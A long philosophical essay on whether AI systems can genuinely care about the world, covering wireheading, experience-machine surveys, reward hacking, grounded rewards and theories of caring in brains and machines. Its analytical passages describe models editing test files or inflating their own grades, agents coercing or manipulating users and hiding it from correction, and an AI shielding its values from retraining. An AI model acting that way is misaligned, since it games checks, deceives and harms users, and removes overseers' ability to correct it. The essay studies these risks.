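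Sahil's answer to wireheading, as to asymbolia, is a dialogue among many parts instead of a single prior. Some of Olds's results fit this idea. How much the rats wanted the current often varied with basic drives, as it did for ordinary rewards, and rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they could press the pedal all day. Having several partly separate concerns can therefore limit how far one false signal takes over. But rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they had the strength. Sahil would need to explain which arrangements of concerns resist a false signal and why. Engineers could then ask whether software can be arranged the same way.

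### Do people care about more than experience?

If people cared only about how their lives felt, they would wirehead if they could. CGF says in the dialogue that people are good at pursuing things they can't observe directly, and gives the example of donating to charity without direct feedback about what his donations do. FGF objects that CGF could be completely wrong about how to judge charities and never find out. CGF accepts the risk, but says he can reduce it by trying harder to get good information. Someone who wanted only the warm feeling of having given would have no reason to try, because a convincing fraud would provide the same feeling.

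In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment that tests how far such concerns go. An "experience machine" can give you any experience you like. You might feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget that you had done so, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy would look after the machines. Nozick expected people to refuse, and many philosophers thought the experiment refuted hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

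Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that only 16% of participants would plug in. But people may have refused for reasons unrelated to valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study disregarded some stipulation, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) reports that some people reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

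The philosopher Felipe de Brigard suspected that people mostly want to keep the life they have, so in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) he reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, then asked whether they would want to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

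Weijers objected that this reverses the bias without removing it, because the machine is now the familiar option. He asked about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris would have much more pleasure in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think the pleasure outweighed it. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy in or out of the machine.

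| Survey | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| de Brigard | Whether to leave the machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| de Brigard | Whether to leave it for prison | 13% |
| de Brigard | Whether to leave it for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | What Boris should do if the machine is much more enjoyable | About 45% |
| Rowland | What Boris should do if both lives are equally enjoyable | 90% |

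Rowland's result is the best evidence that most people care about something besides experience. Pleasure can't explain why 73 people chose reality and only eight chose the machine, since the two lives contain the same amount of it. Seven of the eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland also checked whether people had picked reality despite thinking the choice made no difference, and only one of the 73 said this was their view.

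But the other results suggest that other concerns often outweigh this one. When reality meant prison, 87% of de Brigard's students preferred the machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, also offered people less disruptive options. Only 29% would use a machine, but 53% would take a pill that provided the pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that made them function better. People seem to care about contact with the world, their own comfort and avoiding drastic change, and their choice depends on how much of each is at stake.

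Preferring to stay in the machine also isn't the same as preferring pure pleasure. De Brigard's students might have been thinking of friends and projects they already had. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This fits well with Sahil's view, since he counts simulations as part of reality. Someone who returned to the machine for her friends could still have ordinary human concerns, whereas an agent that programmed its delusion box to report the maximum reward would value friends only as a means of protecting its code.

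### Where Sahil's comparison breaks down

A wireheaded agent has a goal directed at the wrong object. The robot that warms its thermometer can refer to the thermometer, and it must know where the thermometer is and how heat affects it. An ungrounded system's goals might not be about anything. If the system is like the learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, it couldn't set out to warm a thermometer, because it couldn't think about one.

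Sim-you's comfort resembles a wireheaded agent's reward in that it stays high while the alien computer overheats. But sim-you's sense of temperature accurately tracks its simulated room and body.

These differences appear when someone tells each of them the truth. The wireheaded robot already knows that the room is cold, so telling it changes nothing. Telling sim-you that the computer is overheating would give sim-you a reason to act. An ungrounded system might produce a suitable reply without understanding what the message was about. To fix these problems, the robot needs different scoring, sim-you needs information and some means of acting on it, and the ungrounded system needs a connection between its symbols and the world.

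Sahil can defend the comparison by pointing out that a mind lacks referentiality if it fails at either knowing or caring. The wireheaded robot knows about the room but doesn't care about it, and in that respect it doesn't share our "reality". He also claims only that an intelligence without referentiality is "almost like" a wireheaded one. The comparison is fair if it means a capable system may be indifferent to the things its makers had in mind.

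It doesn't support Sahil's further prediction that such a system will be poor at defending itself. The prediction-seeking agent fits that description better because it blinds itself, while the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and still watch for danger. So the prediction depends on which kind of wirehead Sahil has in mind. An AI that lacks only care for people could still protect its reward very effectively. Sahil's prediction is more plausible if the AI also lacks knowledge of what it runs on, but then that ignorance explains the poor defense, and calling the AI "blissed-out" adds nothing to the explanation.

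### Reward hacking and models that grade themselves

An AI system is "reward hacking" when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Not all reward hacking is wireheading. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon learns that driving in circles is the best way to do both. Its sensors correctly report that it is moving and avoiding obstacles, but the designers rewarded the wrong behaviour. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list wireheading and misspecified reward functions as separate sources of misalignment.

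One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the system would keep its high score if nobody could tamper with the measurement. The circling robot would, but the robot with the warm thermometer wouldn't. Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts lists, and is rewarded for each test the program passes. If it memorizes the answers to the ten test lists, it has exploited a badly specified task, because the tests are too narrow. If it edits the test file so that every program passes, it has interfered with the measurement, as the robot did with the thermometer.

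The model that edited the test file might be trying to obtain reward, or it might have learned during training that it should make tests pass. These two motives can lead to different behavior after training, when there may be no reward to obtain. If someone tells the model that an expert will read the program and ignore the tests, a model that wants a good grade should stop editing the file and write code that will impress the expert. If it keeps editing the file, passing tests has probably become its goal, or at least its habit.

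A model that grades its own work is closer to the delusion box, because it produces its own reward signal. Suppose a model writes a summary and gives it a mark out of 10. A careful reader would give it a 6, and with more effort the model could write one that deserved an 8. If the model's own mark is its reward, it can get 10 for the original summary by writing "10". Training will then favour high marks whether or not the summaries improve. If the reward is the careful reader's mark instead, the model gains nothing by inflating its own.

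An experiment can separate these effects by training one copy of the model on its own marks and another on the reader's, then comparing each copy's marks with those of a second reader who had no part in the training. If only the copy trained on its own marks becomes too generous, and its summaries don't improve, its control over the reward caused the inflation. This fits the definition of wireheading, because the model gets high marks without writing the good summaries that high marks should indicate.

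A model that learned to give itself a 10 would still be doing something much simpler than Ring and Orseau's agents, which work out that the box exists, estimate its value and decide to use it. A language model may need none of this. If training rewards the number 10, the model becomes more likely to write 10, as it would any other rewarded word, even if it has no idea that a reward exists. It would be better evidence of a plan to obtain reward if a model marked itself honestly and began inflating its marks only when it learned that they would count.

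Stronger evidence that a model planned to tamper with its evaluation would also be stronger evidence of reference. To disable a test, a model has to find the file that contains it, work out what the test checks and predict what will happen when the file changes. A system that can do this reliably in unfamiliar programs represents its own evaluation well. Sophisticated tampering is therefore a sign that a system cares about the wrong things, but it also makes it more likely that the system's words and internal states refer to something.

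## Whether sensors and rewards can make an AI care

A model that tampers with its own evaluation knows a lot about its surroundings but has the wrong concerns. Demski thinks engineers can give a machine better concerns through the reward channel, which he calls "care-shaping". In a footnote to *Questioning Computationalism*, Sahil finds it unclear what kind of caring this would be. He adds that people can call the signal pain or reward, even metaphorically, only because of a "digital precarity". He seems to mean that the program has something at risk inside the computer, since a low score leads to changes in the program.

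In another footnote, Sahil asks what kind of sensors Demski has in mind. He would accept "alive sensors" that had some concern for themselves and belonged to an integrated body, but he says a machine with video cameras might not care much about keeping them intact. Demski thinks reinforcement learning could make the machine care about its cameras.

### A program that monitors its own processor

A commenter on *What, if not agency?* makes a similar proposal about hardware. Engineers would give an AI system signals tied to its processor temperature and battery health, then train it with objectives that make these matter. The commenter says the system would then care about them in the same functional sense that a simulated person cares about simulated temperature.

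Suppose a program answers customers' queries on a single server and receives readings of the processor's temperature. At full speed it answers 100 queries a minute, and the processor settles at 95 °C. At a reduced speed it answers 80, and the processor stays at 75 °C. If the program earns one point per query and the temperature doesn't affect its score, training will favour full speed, even if the program learns to predict the temperature very well. Now suppose the engineers also subtract two points a minute for every degree above 80 °C. Full speed then earns 100 − 30 = 70 points a minute and reduced speed earns 80, so training favours slowing down. With enough training, the program might also learn to slow down before a heatwave or message a technician when the fan fails.

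Sahil can accept all of this. But suppose a log warning shows that the server's power supply is failing. Someone who wanted to keep the server running would report it. The program has only ever lost points for heat, so it may ignore the warning, even though it can't answer any queries without power. The engineers can add a penalty for power faults, but the program may then ignore a failing disk. Each penalty changes what the program does, but it is still unclear whether the program cares about the server or has only learned a list of responses.

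### Pursuing what you can't observe

The character FGF argues that you can optimize only what you get feedback on. Panning for gold works because you can handle the material and have a test that separates gold from sand. CGF replies that agency is "optimization at a distance" and gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. Hitting the target destroys the missile, so it can't learn from the hit, but it can still home in on the target. CGF adds that he can't be completely certain how much money is in his bank account, but he still manages his money.

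The heat-seeking missile shows that a machine can pursue something far away using indirect signals, but it didn't learn to do this by itself. Its designers fired test missiles, saw which ones missed and adjusted the guidance. They also chose heat as the signal, so a pilot can mislead a simple missile by dropping flares. The missile has no separate representation of an aircraft that would let it tell one from a flare.

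CGF's charity donor does have such an idea. She can respond to evidence of fraud because she has a model of the world in which the children she wants to help are different from the charity's reports about them. CGF makes the same point when FGF retreats to the claim that feedback must be "fairly direct". He says indirect feedback is useful only to an agent that can use a model to interpret it.

FGF then asks where the model gets its accuracy, if not from contact with reality. People launch space probes, but natural selection produced people without having a model. CGF suggests that humans could build the necessary understanding into an AI. FGF expects this to be brittle, and CGF answers that AI systems are already more flexible than that.

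Sahil would delete much of this argument, because he doesn't think it matters whether feedback is direct. He asks why you can't map a city from your armchair, even though information about the city reaches you there, and what changes when you step outside. One answer is that walking around lets you choose what to look at and check your guesses. This would explain how you come to know the city but not why you would care about it. Demski's examples don't explain caring either, since the donor already cares about the children and engineers chose the missile's target. Demski still needs to show how a reward could give a new agent an aim like the donor's.

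### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) say they think future agents will learn mostly from their own experience. They argue that such agents need "grounded rewards", which are signals that come from the environment. They contrast these with scores that an expert gives an action without waiting for its consequences. For example, an expert might read a cake recipe and rate it 9 out of 10. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it is dry, that report is a grounded reward even though it comes from a person, because it measures the result of following the recipe.

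Rewarding an AI for real outcomes helps because human raters can reward false answers. A rater who thinks water boils at 100 °C on a mountain may approve too short a cooking time for potatoes. A reward based on whether the potatoes came out soft would correct the mistake.

Silver and Sutton suggest that users could steer an agent through a neural network that calculates its reward from its interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent would learn to increase this reward, while a second process would gradually adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reported being. They say this could correct an agent that was making too many paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources, though they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

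They also expect an agent that learns continuously for years to work around malfunctioning hardware and to change its behaviour when it notices that people are distressed. This would be part of the mutual adjustment Sahil calls integration. But "grounded" describes where a reward comes from, and an agent could have a grounded reward without caring about the person who supplied it. In his lecture slides, Sutton defines reward as "goals in terms of experience". The agent experiences the readings from a user's heart monitor and has to infer the user's health from them.

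Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their agents would be indifferent to people. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes says that adjusting the combination of reward signals doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous.

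An agent might learn not to coerce people before it is able to, because early in training the user will complain whenever it behaves badly and it will lose points. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct bad behaviour this way for now, but he expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. Whether the early lessons would last depends on whether the agent has learned to dislike coercion or only to avoid complaints.

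Byrnes also explains why an agent can learn about people without coming to care about them. If you see Ahmed join a queue and come away with an ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream. You may join the queue if you want some too, but what you learned gives you no reason to care whether Ahmed gets his. Byrnes thinks most people do care a little, because the brain's reward system makes other people's feelings and approval matter to them.

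Byrnes makes an exception for large language models. Basic training on human text gives them human-like behaviour directly, so he counts a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous. He expects this evidence to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He agrees with Sahil that care is hard to produce and that more information won't produce it. But like Demski, he thinks a suitable reward function could, although he says nobody knows how to write one.

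### What reward does to an agent

The agent with the paint shaker behaves as though it wants a high reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with rewards needn't make it want them. Two formulas show why. A trained agent chooses an action a by drawing it from its policy:

a ~ π_θ(a | o)

Here o is what the agent has observed, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. In one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the parameters by

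Δθ = αR∇_θ log π_θ(a | o),

where R is the reward, α sets the size of the change, and the rest is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward appears in the formula for training but not in the formula for acting.

Suppose the program on the server has a single parameter, is equally likely to choose either speed at first, and has α = 0.01. If it tries the reduced speed and earns 80 points, the probability that it chooses that speed next time rises from 50% to about 60%. If it tries full speed instead and earns 70, the probability of reduced speed falls to about 41%. The first change is larger, so over many attempts the program comes to choose the reduced speed more often than full speed. It can do this without any representation of points.

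Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting litter in a bin. The robot has been dealing with litter and bins when the rewards come, so training strengthens tendencies that concern them. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will decide whether to press it based on the tendencies it already has, and these may give it no reason to do so.

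Byrnes describes something similar in people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. They act on what they have learned to value, which can differ from what would reward them. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards will match their values. Byrnes means this partly as a warning, because although we approve when a person does it, an AI that protected its values from its programmers' reward signal would be hard to correct.

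The difference between training and acting is clearest after training ends. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, objects to using the term "reward hacking" when OpenAI's o3 lied to its users, because a model in ordinary use receives no reward. The lying may have earned reward during training, but he says we don't know that it did. Similarly, if the engineers removed the heat penalty once the server program was in use, the program would still slow down when the processor got hot.

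Turner's argument means that results like Ring and Orseau's, which are about ideal agents that maximize reward by definition, don't automatically apply to trained agents. But a trained agent could still come to want reward. If the robot happened to press the button several times during training, it could acquire a tendency to press it. An agent that understands how people score it may also find that thinking about the score is the most reliable way to do well.

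This helps Demski, because a program trained with rewards could end up caring about its processor rather than its score. It also makes "care-shaping" an accurate name for the reward channel. But Sahil can use the argument too, because the channel strengthens whatever the program was doing when it scored well, rather than passing on the engineers' care. Different dispositions might have produced the same score. After training, the program might try to keep its processor cool, or it might slow down whenever it sees a high number. The engineers would have to test it in new conditions to find out which, so Sahil is right that we can't tell from "reward" alone what kind of caring the program has.

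### Scoring the modelled world

Engineers could also try to build the right aim into how an agent plans. A planning agent that maximizes reward chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | a],

the total it expects to receive through its reward channel. Byrnes says that researchers knew of the flaws in such designs by 2011, and cites *Learning What to Value* by Daniel Dewey. Dewey proposed replacing the reward with a utility function U, which assigns a score to the agent's whole history h of actions and observations:

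Σ_h P(h | a) U(h)

P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent chooses a. If the designers aren't sure which utility function is right, the agent can consider several and give each a weight that depends on the evidence:

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent should first use its history to infer the state of the world, s, and then score that state:

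Σ_s P(s | h, a) U(s)

In Demski's terms, P is the agent's map and U is its blueprint.

Suppose the server's temperature sensor is stuck at 65 °C, but the fan has stopped and the processor is making errors. A program of Hibbard's kind might estimate an 80% chance of overheating at full speed. If U gives one point per query and subtracts 50 for overheating, full speed is worth 100 − 0.8 × 50 = 60. Reduced speed is worth 80 if it keeps the processor cool, so the program slows down. A program that maximizes reward and loses points only for high readings expects 100 points at full speed, so it stays at full speed.

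Demski explained in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) why such an agent wouldn't want to tamper with its own scoring. If it considers rewriting U so that overheating earns points, it judges the plan by its current U, which counts the resulting damage as bad, so it rejects the plan. Demski thought this dealt with the easier part of wireheading. The harder part arises when designers can't write down U and the agent has to learn it from people. An agent that treats a user's approval as its evidence of what is good may find it easier to influence the user than to do good.

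The donor in CGF's example resembles Hibbard's agent because she judges a donation by what she thinks it does for the children. Hibbard's design therefore gives Demski a clear account of how a machine that receives only signals could care about something beyond them. But it assumes that U already applies to the right thing.

### Finding the right thing in the model

When engineers write a program's model by hand, they can include a variable called "processor temperature" and refer to it in U. A neural network builds its own model during training, and the numbers inside it have no labels. John Wentworth described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argued that people's values concern latent variables, things they infer rather than observe. For example, you want your friend to be happy, not just to see her smile. But an AI's model might use different concepts, none of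 which matches what you mean by "happy".

To find a pattern inside the network that represents temperature, engineers could measure the processor with laboratory instruments and look for a pattern that predicts the measurements. If the built-in sensor always agreed with the instruments, the pattern might represent the sensor's reading instead of the temperature, so the engineers would need to include cases in which the sensor was wrong. They can identify those cases because the instruments measure temperature independently of the sensor. To find a pattern for happiness, they would have to rely largely on what people say about how they feel, and the pattern might represent those reports instead of happiness.

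The pointers problem resembles Sahil's complaint because both concern how a mind can be directed at one particular thing in the world. But the pointers problem arises even if the program's model is accurate and its planning is perfect. Connecting the program more closely to its own hardware wouldn't identify which of its internal patterns stood for a user's happiness.

### How a brain might come to care about other people

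Like a machine, a human brain has no direct access to other minds. It receives signals from nerves and chemicals in the blood, and its rewards arise inside the skull, yet people care about one another. If that is enough for a brain, being limited to observations and rewards can't by itself prevent a machine from caring. FGF calls this picture of the brain "dead wrong". Sahil prefers to call it "critical, but not central", because it leaves out the caring of the brain's cells.

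Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), proposes a mechanism that needs only information processing. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part follows instructions in the genes and produces basic rewards. The learning part starts with random connections and builds up everything a person knows as unlabelled patterns. The genes therefore can't contain the rule "feel good when Zoe is happy", because nothing in them indicates which pattern will come to represent Zoe, or happiness.

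He suggests that the brain gets around this as follows:

1. Inborn detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal in the steering part that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. The brain learns which thoughts accompany this signal, so the signal also comes on when you think about Zoe while she is away.
3. Other circuits learn to predict your own pleasure, pain and stress from the patterns that represent feelings. They learn only while you are paying attention to your own body.
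4. When you notice Zoe, your attention leaves your own body for a fraction of a second. The patterns for feelings then reflect how Zoe seems to feel, and the circuits that learned from your feelings respond to hers.
5. The steering part receives a prediction of displeasure while the signal for another person is on. It treats the displeasure as Zoe's and produces a reward or penalty in you.

Whether Zoe's displeasure makes you feel bad depends on whether your brain classes her as a friend or an enemy. A simplified formula for the reward is

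r = i × f × p,

where p is how pleased she seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and i is how important the encounter feels. If a friend seems unhappy (p = −0.6) at an important moment (i = 2), the result is −1.2, and you want to help. If an enemy seems equally unhappy, the result is 1.2, and you enjoy it.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. When Zoe makes eye contact, she catches your attention while she is thinking about you. You therefore often get this reward when she is pleased with you, and you learn to seek her approval.

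Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictions, but he calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes the theory as a sketch. He mentions a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. This fits the idea of a setting for friends and enemies, but he points out that something simpler, such as an inborn reward for hearing a happy squeak, could explain why rats help each other.

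Beren Millidge has proposed a simpler theory, that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards. If you have learned that pain is bad for you, and your brain represents other people's pain in a similar way, you will tend to find theirs bad too. Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, a machine that learns to predict its rewards might acquire some empathy without special design. If Byrnes is right, engineers will have to copy or invent the necessary circuit, and leave out the part that produces spite.

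Byrnes's theory also gives Sahil some support. The steering part can respond to Zoe's stress because it has its own stress state, but Byrnes says it couldn't use the information that she was looking at a saxophone. If his theory is right, people's care for others is built from responses they have to their own condition. An AI without such responses would lack what the circuit needs, though the theory doesn't say that only living cells could produce them.

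### When the model changes

An agent with the right aim can lose it by learning more. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's utility function scores the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old function may not apply to them.

The server program, for instance, might begin with a model in which the processor has one temperature, and a utility function that counts anything above 80 °C as bad. It later discovers that the processor has 16 cores, each with its own temperature. One core is at 110 °C and the other 15 are at 70 °C. The average is 72.5 °C, which is safe by the old standard, but the hottest core is in danger. The program's original aim doesn't determine whether it should care about the average or the hottest core.

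De Blanc considered translating the old aim into the new model. The agent looks for a mapping φ that pairs each new state s′ with the old states that behave most like it, then calculates

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) U(s).

This gives the program an answer, but it may be wrong. The average core temperature may behave more like the old single temperature than the hottest core's temperature does. The program would then keep the average at a safe level while one core burned out. To choose correctly, it would need to take into account that its makers cared about temperature because heat damages processors.

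In Demski's example, an uploaded person's idea of "brain temperature" splits in two. This ontological crisis is easy to resolve because the person knows that one temperature affects their comfort and the other their survival. Sahil's use of Egan's law suggests that people usually keep their concerns through such changes. A crisis is harder to resolve if, for example, you want nobody to suffer and then become convinced that a computer program could suffer. You have to decide whether you cared about all suffering or only that of people and animals, and you may not be able to tell from your earlier feelings.

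Rewards can help if they continue after the model changes. If the program loses points when a core burns out, it can learn that the hottest core matters. Silver and Sutton's agents, which keep learning for years, would have many chances to learn this way. But an agent can learn this way only from mistakes that it survives and that somebody has arranged to penalize.

### Where the first concern comes from

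The program can detect through its observation channel that one core is at 110 °C, and it can learn through its reward channel to respond, but neither channel explains why the server is worth keeping. In people, genes supply the first concerns. A language model picks up some of the concerns of the people who wrote its training text, and the engineers who designed the server program had their own reasons for wanting the server to run. CGF is therefore right that humans can build in the concerns an AI needs to start with. Sensors and rewards can then correct those concerns and extend them to new things, as when a child who already dislikes pain learns to avoid stoves.

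Sahil thinks people can't connect up an aim "manually" and expect it to hold. In a comment on an earlier draft of the dialogue, he compares this to creating friendship by force and predicts that the "body" of such a system will fall apart. Engineers could test this by training the server program with penalties for overheating, disk errors and low battery charge, then stopping the penalties and running it for several years on ageing hardware. If it reported the failing power supply, which had never been covered by a penalty, a few narrow rewards would have produced a wider concern for the server, as Demski expects. If it let every unfamiliar fault get worse until someone added another penalty, Sahil's prediction would look much stronger.

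## Whether caring requires a body, a life to lose, or feeling

If the server program's hardware fails, the engineers can load a saved copy onto another machine and it will carry on as before. Some philosophers and scientists think animals care about things, and programs don't, because an animal can't be restored from a copy. Others think that to care, a machine would need the chemistry of living cells, or the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

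### Staying alive as the source of concern

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that organisms have a concern for their own existence because they must act to stay alive. An organism constantly replaces its matter and keeps only its form, so it has to eat and breathe, and it dies if it stops. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter and doesn't have to do anything. Food is therefore good for a mouse even if nobody has assigned food a value. Engineers of his time said that a torpedo that used feedback to steer towards a ship had a purpose. Jonas answered that the purpose belonged to the people who fired it.

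The anthropologist Terrence Deacon tried to explain how such purposes could arise from chemistry. In *Incomplete Nature* (2011), he coined the word "ententional" for things like hopes, values and purposes, which he thinks science can explain only by taking account of what is absent. Thirst, for example, concerns water that the animal doesn't have.

Deacon's simplest model is an imaginary chemical system called an autogen. Some of its molecules speed up each other's production, and a by-product of these reactions assembles into a shell that keeps the molecules from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and tend to rebuild it. Each process therefore preserves the conditions for the other. Deacon thinks such a system is the simplest thing that can have interests.

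Reviewing *Incomplete Nature* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that Deacon's heavy terminology often hid question-begging. The autogen is open to this criticism. A chipped crystal in a saturated solution can regrow its corner, but few people would say it has an interest in being whole. Deacon can reply that the autogen's parts maintain one another, while the crystal only settles into a stable state. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why being whole should matter to the autogen.

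Jonas's idea is more plausible as an account of where caring began than as a requirement for all caring. If doctors made a woman immortal, she would no longer have a life to lose, but she would still care about her brother. Having a life to lose isn't enough for that kind of care either, since a bacterium can die from lack of food but doesn't care about anyone.

### Neurons that have to earn their energy

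In *Competition in the brain*, Daniel Dennett (2008) tried to explain the common intuition that a computer could never care about anything. He thought the explanation might be a lack of internal risk, and he considered silicon no less suitable for caring than organic molecules. He pointed out that a computer supplies power to all its circuits, however useful they are, so its "internal economy" contains no risks or opportunities. Brain cells, he suggested, compete for energy and raw materials, and the successful ones gain influence over the networks they belong to. He thought most other cells in the body were more like worker ants.

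Dennett returned to the idea in a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, where he compared computers to centrally planned economies and brains to free-for-all capitalism. His evidence included an experiment in which the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich mapped the areas of a monkey's brain that responded to each finger, joined two fingers together for a few weeks, and then mapped the areas again. The two fingers now shared a single, smaller area, and the neurons this freed had taken on other work. Dennett said neurons look for work because those that don't find any will die.

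He also explained why Deacon's book had impressed him. A chess program gets its energy from a wall socket, and its designers leave energy capture and self-repair for later. Deacon thinks that putting these off gives such machines the wrong architecture. *Has Dennett Undercut His Own Position* (2015) quotes a passage from Dennett's review of the book, in which Dennett explains that Deacon considers these machines "parasitical". They depend on users for their energy, their upkeep, the interpretation of their symbols and their reason for existing.

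It is unclear how far Deacon changed Dennett's mind. *Romantic Science or Something Missing* (2014) quotes the review as saying Dennett was "re-examining fundamental working assumptions". But in the talk he said he thought the book very important but didn't agree with it "at all", and he still defended the comparison between brains and computers. He had published his idea about competing neurons three years before Deacon's book came out.

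The biology is uncertain too. In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski doubts that idle neurons starve, since neurons receive a basic supply of energy however active they are. A commenter in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* objects that too little selection acts on neurons during one lifetime for the selfish-neuron idea to explain much. Merzenich's experiment shows that neurons can change function, but not that they do so to avoid starvation.

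Even if Dennett was right about neurons, programmers can easily create competition in software, as Demski and a commenter on the talk point out. Suppose a server starts 50 small programs with 100 credits each. A second of processor time costs one credit, each correct answer earns five, and the server deletes any program that runs out of credits. The programs really compete for processor time, just as two chess programs really play chess. Deacon could object that none of them has to capture its own energy, but they face the risks and opportunities that Dennett said computers lack. Facing them gives the programs no obvious reason to care about the people who ask the questions.

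### Neglect and many centres of care

Sahil gives a different reason for wanting concern throughout a system. He claims that things decay when an agent doesn't value them for their own sake, and says there must be "some kind of density" of such values. Demski thinks it would be enough for the agent to care just as strongly about things as a means to something else.

Suppose the program estimates a 10% chance that the server's failing power supply will give out today, which would leave 100,000 queries unanswered. The expected loss is 10,000 queries, and reporting the fault would lose only 500, so the program reports it. If the program wrongly puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is only 100 queries, so it doesn't report the fault. Valuing the power supply for its own sake wouldn't help, because an agent that attached the same value to it and made the same mistake would also underestimate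 the expected loss. A separate circuit that called a technician whenever the voltage dropped would help, because it wouldn't depend on the program's estimate.

So Demski is right about strength, and Sahil is right that it is risky for one central agent to look after everything. But Demski's reply has a limit, because an agent that values a power supply only as a means will stop looking after it if a cheaper one becomes available. Being abandoned does no harm to a power supply, but it would matter a great deal to a person whom an AI valued only for being useful.

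Sahil proposes replacing a single prior with a dialogue among many parts, which might make neglect less likely. FGF compares the standard design for a robot to a large company whose managers don't talk to their employees. The managers never hear about problems that low-level employees can't raise, but they couldn't cope if everyone reported everything, so the company needs a way to pass on what matters.

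CGF says he can buy a faster chip, but not a smarter chief executive to read every report. Animals need some reflexes in the spinal cord because signals take too long to reach the brain and return, but electronic signals are much faster. He also points to encephalization, the evolutionary trend towards concentrating nerve cells in the head, as evidence that bringing information together is useful. FGF answers that even a central brain must select what deserves attention. CGF agrees, but says that information processing can also make that selection.

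Organ transplants illustrate Demski's objection that the concerns of cells may not carry over to the whole person. A patient with a new kidney wants to keep it, but her immune cells, which are alive and responsive, attack it. The attack could kill her, and she has to take drugs to restrain the cells.

When the needs of cells do affect the whole person, biologists can often identify the signal. For example, fat cells release a hormone called leptin. When the body's fat stores shrink, leptin levels fall, and the hypothalamus responds by making the person hungry. A tumour, by contrast, can grow for years without sending any signal that the person notices. This supports Demski, because a robot could have signals like leptin. Sahil's suggestion is still useful as engineering advice to build many monitors that can act without central approval, but he hasn't shown that each monitor needs to be alive.

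### How much of a cell a machine would have to copy

The philosopher Rosa Cao gives a more detailed reason to doubt that any suitable program could do what a brain does. She accepts functionalism but argues that a part's function limits what it can be made of, and that neurons have many functions. For instance, some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells, affects how those cells signal, and widens blood vessels. An artificial neuron that only sent electrical pulses at the right times would not have these effects. To reproduce more of a neuron's functions, engineers would have to make the device more like a neuron.

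A computationalist can answer that if engineers replaced the whole brain, the blood vessels would have no living cells left to feed, and the engineers could leave out the processes that only kept cells alive. But nitric oxide is involved in both upkeep and signalling, so it isn't obvious which of its effects they could safely omit.

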